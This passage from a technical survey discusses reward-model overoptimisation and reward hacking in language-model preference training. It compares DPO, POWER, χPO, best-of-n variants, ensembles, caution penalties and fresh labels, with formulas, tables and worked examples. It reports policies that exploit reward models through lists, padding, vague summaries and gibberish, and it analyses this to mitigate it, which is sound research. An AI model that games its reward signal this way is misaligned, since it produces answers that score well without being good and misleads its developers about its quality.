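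Their toy experiment doesn't depend on that calculation. A small network learned to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Two of the ten responses never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two unseen responses became more likely. The effect was mildest when the preferred and rejected responses were both likely initially, as they are when the model being trained has written them.

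Results on real models were less consistent. On maths problems, a 13-billion-parameter model got full marks from GPT-4 on 32.2% of answers before DPO. DPO on the model's own answers raised this to 37.1%, while DPO on pairs in which both responses came from elsewhere lowered it to 26.8%. For a 33-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%, so outside data worked almost as well as the model's own answers.

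Razin's refusal pairs also came from the model being trained, yet they produced the worst collapse. Filtering probably explains the difference. Yan's team had GPT-4 pick the best and worst of eight answers and dropped prompts where all the answers were equally good or bad, whereas most of Razin's pairs contained two refusals. Sampling from the current model seems to help only if the two responses differ in the quality that training is meant to improve.

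The number of acceptable answers may explain the rest of the disagreement. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability that leaves one of them can easily land on another. Maths problems and unsafe requests have few acceptable answers, so the probability is more likely to land on a bad one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* gives this reason for earlier findings that DPO tends to lower scores on maths and reasoning. The explanation also fits Shi's results on factual questions. No one has tested it directly by varying only the number of good answers.

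### Responses that annotators rated too seldom

Rated responses can also cause problems if their ratings are unreliable. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking that arise from sparse data. In Type I, a poor response looks good by chance, and the policy learns to produce it. In Type II, a good response looks bad by chance, and the policy stops producing it, which can make a good starting model worse.

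Suppose response A appears in nearly every comparison, and response C, whose true reward is one point lower, appears once, against A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, no other label contradicts the result, so the loss pushes C above A. Staying close to the reference policy does little to prevent this if the reference policy already produces C fairly often.

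Rashidinejad and Tian construct problems with three responses in which DPO, IPO and SimPO fail in both ways. χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL divergence, also fails if β is small enough. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy loses more than 0.15 in the Type I problem and more than 0.1 in the Type II problem, each with a probability of at least 10%. That 10% is about the chance that a rare pair appears exactly once (37%) and gets the wrong label (27%). A larger dataset therefore helps only if it covers the rare response more often.

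They also criticise some earlier proofs that DPO fails, because those proofs change the model's parameters for responses that have no data, which gradient training would not do. The objection is fair for a model with a separate score for each response, but weaker for a language model, where all responses share weights.

Their remedy for Type I is called POWER. It drops the KL penalty and instead rewards policies for spreading their probability, measured by a weighted entropy:

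H_w(π) = −Σ w(y) × π(y) × log π(y)

The weight w(y) is one over the response's length, so that long responses don't dominate. The policy also has to do well under a pessimistic reward function, which fits the comparisons but gives the policy as low a reward as possible. Such a function can give a low reward to a response with little data and still fit the comparisons, so the policy gains little by favouring that response.

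The whole problem reduces to a single loss, where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and |y| a response's length:

−log σ(β × [log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻)/|y⁻| + 1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|]) − ηβ × log π(y⁺)/|y⁺|

The last term grows when the preferred response becomes less likely, so the loss no longer depends only on a difference. In the invented example at the start, with η = 0.1 and all lengths equal to 1, policy X now has the lowest loss, at 0.34, compared with 0.64 for Y and 0.42 for Z. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER's shortfall against the best policy that the data cover well shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

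POWER still fails on the Type II problem, so its designers add dynamic labels. Each label starts at 1, meaning full trust in the annotator, and moves at every step towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the policy. For a pair with a single label, that value is the probability that the current policy already assigns to the annotator's choice. Common pairs change the policy before their labels have moved much, while rare pairs affect it so slowly that their labels move first and the policy stays near its starting point. The proof covers a setting where the same pairs recur. In a text dataset almost every pair appears only once, so the distinction between common and rare pairs applies only loosely, to groups of similar pairs.

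They tested both versions on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, using a small dataset (HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs) and a larger one (UltraFeedback, about 61,000). The "base" models had only basic fine-tuning and learned from existing responses, while the "instruct" models were finished chatbots that learned from their own. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with Arena-Hard win rates in brackets:

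| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5 (10.0) | 40.9 (29.6) | 22.5 (13.3) | 44.2 (38.4) |
| SimPO | 25.4 (13.7) | 43.2 (32.6) | 24.4 (16.4) | 43.2 (26.8) |
| POWER | 29.6 (19.0) | 43.5 (31.5) | 23.7 (16.0) | 46.9 (38.0) |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5 (21.5) | 47.2 (34.8) | 27.0 (17.3) | 49.0 (41.5) |

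With dynamic labels, POWER beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.1 to 11.5 on Arena-Hard. χPO did better than POWER on Arena-Hard in the second setting, scoring 35.8. POWER also kept the starting model's ability at school maths, which SimPO lowered in some settings.

These gains are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it works by preventing the two types of reward hacking. In the first setting, SimPO achieves about half of the method's improvement over DPO, although Rashidinejad and Tian prove that SimPO suffers from both types. The benchmarks measure the finished models, so they also don't show whether quality peaks later in training.

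### Why best-of-n sampling avoids this

Best-of-n sampling scores every response before returning it, and it chooses only among responses just sampled from the reference policy. In the example with three responses, the reference policy produces the unrated one 20% of the time. Even if a reward model wrongly scored that response above the other two, best-of-4 would return it 59% of the time, whereas policies Y and Z produce it about 96% of the time.

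Razin's refusal data allow a more realistic comparison of best-of-2 and DPO. Llama refused 74.4% of the time, and both of its responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so at most about 79% of the prompts had at least one refusal. Best-of-2 with the same judge would therefore have refused between 74% and 79% of the time. After DPO training on the same kind of responses and the same judgements, the model refused 33.4% of the time.

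Best-of-n is safer in this respect, but it has to sample several responses every time someone uses the model, and it can't produce a good answer that the reference policy never writes. A model trained with a preference loss can learn to write such answers, because training on one pair also changes the probability of responses that nobody rated. The same effect improves answers to new prompts, so a developer can't simply turn it off.

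## Which countermeasures raise the peak, and which only stop the optimisation earlier?

Some countermeasures stop optimisation before it goes past the peak of gold reward, and others raise the peak. Papers often obscure this difference by reporting gold reward at the end of a long run. By then the unprotected method's gold reward has fallen, so a countermeasure can look impressive just because it stopped the optimisation in time. A fairer comparison is with the unprotected method at its own best setting.

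Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly except in the top 5%. Gold reward equals the rank u up to u = 0.95, then falls linearly to 0 at u = 1.

| How the response is chosen | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| One draw | 0.475 |
| Best-of-6 (the best n) | 0.719 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.344 |
| Policy tilted by rank, at its best strength | 0.702 |
| Best-of-50 after correcting the ranking | 0.931 |

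In this invented example, no method that simply favours higher-ranked responses can average more than 0.776. Any such method is equivalent to choosing a top slice of the ranking at random and sampling evenly from it, and the best slice, the top 22%, averages 0.776. Correcting the ranking removes that limit, and more draws then always help. But a correction requires information about which high-scoring responses are bad, which the proxy reward alone doesn't provide.

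### Stopping and softening

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting for a sampling method. The developer collects responses with both proxy and gold scores and converts the proxy scores to ranks. For best-of-n sampling, the algorithm then looks for the n at which gold reward stops rising:

∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

As before, r(u) is the average gold reward at rank u. The developer needs gold scores only once, for calibration, and uses only the proxy after that. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the gold scores from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If that judge can itself be exploited, HedgeTune will find the point where the judge's score peaks, which may not be where the true reward peaks.

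Gold reward can have several peaks, so the equation can have several solutions. The estimator from *WebGPT* avoids this problem because it estimates the whole curve, so the developer can pick the highest point.

Soft best-of-n keeps n fixed and makes the choice less greedy. It returns response i with probability

e^(λ × rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λ × rⱼ)

where rᵢ is the response's proxy reward and the sum covers all n candidates. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. With very many candidates, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy with β = 1/λ. When the proxy scores are ranks, the best λ is the one at which rank and gold reward are uncorrelated among the selected responses. Below that value, higher-ranked responses are still better on average, so a greedier choice helps.

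Best-of-Poisson avoids the drawback of having two settings to tune by using only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. Its average gold reward is therefore a weighted average of best-of-n's average gold rewards at different values of n, so it can't beat the best single n.

Khalaf and colleagues tested softening on a synthetic proxy that was wrong only among its highest-scoring responses. When the error affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at about 50 draws. That comparison uses the same n for both methods, rather than the n at which ordinary best-of-n does best. In the invented example, softening a large pool gives about 0.70, twice as much as best-of-50, but best-of-6 does slightly better with far fewer draws. Softening is therefore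 most useful when n is already fixed for other reasons.

They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When gold reward rose and then fell, they could find settings near the peak for all three sampling methods. When optimising against a proxy lowered gold reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

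The KL penalty in Gao's experiments belongs with these methods, since it affected gold reward in the same way as early stopping.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. The models rank some responses differently, so the combined score can produce a different ranking from any single model's.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and colleagues, compares three ways of combining scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between models. Some invented scores show how they differ:

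| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

Suppose five reward models score three responses, A, B and C, and only A is good. One model overrates B so badly that the mean ranks B above A, while the two cautious rules rank A above B. But all five models overrate C, so every rule ranks C first.

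Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Gold reward didn't fall under either cautious rule for combining the proxies' scores, but it did fall under the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

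Those percentages compare final scores, so they combine any rise in the peak with the benefit of avoiding a decline. Some rise is likely, because averaging cancels independent errors. In the earlier example, quality and error are both normal with a variance of 1, and best-of-100 reaches a gold reward of 1.77. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises gold reward to 2.29. If half of each model's error variance is shared, gold reward reaches only 1.98 with five models and 2.05 with an unlimited number. Coste and colleagues likewise found little benefit from a fifth model in most cases.

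Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Both cautious ensemble rules reduced it, but they needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. With the ensemble, the policy could therefore move further from its starting point while still improving.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models differ when their random seeds differ. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 reward models of a given size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But on two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 candidates was best more than half the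 time.

On Reddit summarisation, best-of-n with an average single reward model produced summaries that beat the starting model's in 85.3% of cases. The figure rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five separate runs. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, and each member had 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The judge was a still larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons, so it might share the ensembles' errors, but a separate judge, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles to single models. Explicit declines were reported only under reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further, so the best-of-n gains probably reflect better selection rather than earlier stopping.

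Ensembles didn't remove the exploits that their members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since vague summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can disagree usefully near their training data but make the same mistake far from it, so their disagreement stays low and doesn't reveal the error.

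The test of shared exploits combined the reward models' scores only by taking the mean, the least cautious rule. Policies trained against three of the five individual models wrote lists about half the time. If the other two models scored lists lower, using the lowest score might have helped. But the team found that the lowest score generally worked worse than the other rules, so a more cautious rule isn't a dependable fix.

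Taking the lowest score also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set. If one model's scores are 10 points lower for some prompt, the rule will use only that model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

Later work has mostly reduced the memory and computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Three scoring layers on one shared network performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which separate low-rank adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a shared network) resisted reward hacking better than separate scoring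 layers. It also describes methods that average the weights of several reward models into one. However, sharing one pretrained network limits the diversity that Eisenstein's team found most useful.

### Pessimism and coverage

A pessimistic method lowers its estimate of a response's quality when little evidence supports that estimate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much this can help when the developer has a fixed reward model and can draw any number of responses.

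Their analysis depends on coverage, which describes how readily the reference policy produces the responses that a better policy would give. They measure it with the coefficient

C(π) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y), over responses y drawn from π

A low C means good coverage. The reference policy has C = 1. If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference policy gives it once in 50 tries, C is 50. For best-of-n sampling, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, provided individual responses are rare.

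Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses. Under another policy, the average error is the reference policy's average of (π/π_ref) × error. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the size of this to

√(average of (π/π_ref)² × average of error²) = ε√C

For best-of-n, the limit on how much the reward model can overrate the selected responses on average grows roughly as ε√(n/2). If gold reward runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.07 at n = 100, 0.22 at n = 1,000 and 0.71 at n = 10,000. More draws make it easier to find a good response, but they also give rare errors more influence. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n must eventually get worse on some problems as n grows, although a well-chosen n can be optimal if the target policy makes no single response too much more likely than the base policy does.

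No sampling method can avoid the reward model's errors altogether. For any method and any coverage target C of at least 16 that the problem allows, there is a case in which the method does worse than some policy with that coverage by at least ε√C/4. Drawing more samples can't lower this minimum gap, but a more accurate reward model or better coverage can.

A penalty on C gives a guarantee close to that limit. For any positive β, ε√C is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), so

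average gold reward ≥ average proxy reward − βC/2 − ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy. Maximising the average proxy reward minus βC/2 therefore gives the policy with the highest guaranteed gold reward. C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, so this is a chi-squared penalty. The best policy gives each response a ratio of

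π(y)/π_ref(y) = max(0, (proxy reward − c)/β)

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Applying the error limit to both this policy and a target policy shows that this policy falls short of the target by at most βC + ε²/β, where C is now the target's coefficient. Setting β = ε/√C reduces this to 2ε√C, which is within a factor of eight of the lower limit and doesn't grow with the number of draws.

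KL divergence doesn't give this protection, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy that produced one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Its C is about 100,000, so a chi-squared penalty would be very large.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a sampling method called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws responses from the reference policy and randomly accepts or rejects them so that the accepted responses approximate samples from the penalised policy. Past a certain point, extra draws make the approximation more accurate but don't optimise the learned reward any harder. In an experiment on the GSM8K maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n, but didn't fall under InferenceTimePessimism.

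This method usually doesn't raise the peak, because it keeps the reward model's ranking. Its inventors report several cases in which it reached a higher maximum than best-of-n. But in a later paper that shares an author with theirs, the method struggled to beat best-of-n at the best n for most combinations of model and reward. The developer also has to choose β, and its theoretical best value depends on ε and C, which can't be determined from the proxy scores.

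### Chi-squared penalties in preference losses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a similar penalty in χPO, a variant of DPO that penalises both chi-squared and KL divergence. Let z be the ratio π/π_ref for a response. DPO's implicit reward is β log z. Adding the chi-squared penalty, with suitable scaling, changes it to

β × (z + log z)

The new term discourages large increases in a response's probability. Suppose β is 0.1, the rejected response stays at its reference probability, and training widens the margin to 1. DPO would have to make the preferred response about 22,000 times as likely, but χPO only about nine times.

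Under χPO's guarantee, the amount of data needed to match a policy depends on how well the reference policy covers that policy. For methods without pessimism, this amount typically depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

χPO still gives the policy some freedom to favour unrated responses. In the earlier three-response example, policy X made the preferred response more likely, while Y and Z moved nearly all the probability to the unrated one. With β = 1, χPO's loss is 0.12 for X, 0.28 for Y and 0.09 for Z. It separates X from Y, which DPO's loss doesn't, but it still favours Z. Lowering both rated responses remains cheap, because log z dominates when z is small.

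χPO's guarantee concerns how much data it needs, so it doesn't show whether χPO reaches a higher peak than DPO. The same question is open for POWER, another pessimistic method, because its benchmark results cover only finished models. Length regularisation improved length-corrected win rates, but performance still rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

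In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a method called caution, which lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. This can change the ranking of responses, so it can in principle raise the peak without new gold labels.

The method takes a reward model's internal features, the numbers in one of its hidden layers, and trains a small network to predict them. The training responses come from the reference policy, so the small network predicts well on typical text and tends to fail on unusual text. Its squared prediction error becomes the penalty:

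adjusted score = proxy reward − λ × prediction error

Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest adjusted score. Training needs prompts but no ratings, and calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the response.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and OASST, an open reward model. The small network trained only on GSM8K, so the other two tests show how well the penalty transfers to harder maths and to mixed reasoning tasks. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512:

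| Score used for selection | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined score raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points and nearly removed the decline. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, but their figures include a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

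The penalty alone beat the reward model on all three tests, and beat the combination on two. Much of the gain therefore comes from choosing typical responses rather than from using the reward model more safely. Typical responses may also follow the required answer format more often. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer contained a reasoning mistake but also lacked the required marker before the final number. The penalty promoted a short, correct answer that had the marker.

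The 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a formatting problem, because many of its questions are multiple choice and guessing should score far higher. Many of the selected responses probably gave no answer that the grading program could read. Rejecting unreadable answers is useful, but a simple format check might achieve much of the gain. A comparison after removing badly formatted answers would show how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning.

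Two other tests support the basic mechanism. Predicting the features of a random network, an older technique for detecting novelty, never raised accuracy above the reward model's peak. A more powerful predictor did worse than a simple one, apparently because it could predict the features of unusual responses too.

Caution should work best against rare and strange exploits, such as gibberish that a reward model scores highly. Ensembles are weak against these exploits because their members can all be wrong together far from the training data. Caution is less likely to stop an exploit that already appears often in the reference policy's answers, such as padding or bold text. It will also penalise an excellent answer that is unlike the others. The method's inventors ran the published tests, which cover one small policy and mostly one reward model, so the result still needs independent replication.

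### Fresh labels and searches for exploits

New comparisons can correct the ranking directly, especially when the responses come from the optimised policy. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 is gibberish that the reward model scores above everything else. Among 1,000 random pairs, only about two would contain gibberish and an ordinary response. If each response were instead the winner of its own best-of-1,000 sample, about 470 pairs would, so labelling winners collects evidence of the mistake over 200 times as fast.

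Gao and colleagues predicted that k rounds of fresh labels would give a bonus of βd log k, which also implies a higher peak. Each round repeats the original curve over a distance of d/k, so the peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the distance and k² times the KL divergence. In the invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.79 at 20 nats to 7.17 at 321 nats.

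That prediction assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew in their own runs, and they expected the formula to fail when rounds became too short. Fresh labels also do not reduce the ordinary noise captured by α. The formula leaves out the cost of labels, but a developer must pay for enough comparisons in each round to keep the new reward model as good as the last.

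Wolf's experiments partly support this, since most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Wang and colleagues raise another objection, arguing that repeated rounds can leave a policy and its evaluator with shared blind spots. Labellers who like padded answers would keep rewarding padding, so fresh labels correct a reward model's mistakes about its labellers but not the labellers' own mistakes.

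A developer can also search for exploits deliberately, have people judge the results, and add them to the training comparisons. This could fix a problem before a policy exploits it. The main difficulty, as Yu and colleagues point out, is that nobody can list every way to fool a reward model, although good answers are fairly easy to collect. A failed search, like the one Kwa's team ran on Starling, is also weak evidence of safety, because it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences. Adversarial search can raise the peak when it finds errors that optimisation would otherwise have reached, but after one exploit is removed, the policy may just use another.

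The table compares each method with the unprotected one at its best setting.

| Method | Does it raise the peak? | What it needs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune with best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson | No | Gold scores for one calibration | Khalaf and colleagues found settings near the peak for trained proxies |
| Soft best-of-n | Little evidence that it does | Gold scores to choose λ, and n draws | About 10% above ordinary best-of-n at the same n, from about 50 draws |
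| InferenceTimePessimism | Sometimes | Many draws and a well-chosen β | No decline on GSM8K, but seldom better than the best n |
| χPO | Unknown | Preference pairs | A guarantee on the data needed to match a well-covered policy |
| Ensembles | Yes, when errors differ | Usually three to five reward models, or a cheaper shared version | Win rate of 90% against 85.3% for a single model (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
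| Caution | Yes on GSM8K | Unrated responses and a small extra network | Peak accuracy of 82.6% against 79.3% (Yu and colleagues) |
| Fresh labels | Probably, for a few rounds | New comparisons every round | Predicted gain of βd log k, with most of the measured improvement in three rounds |
| Search for exploits | Only if it finds errors that matter | A search method and human judgements | No measured rise in the peak |
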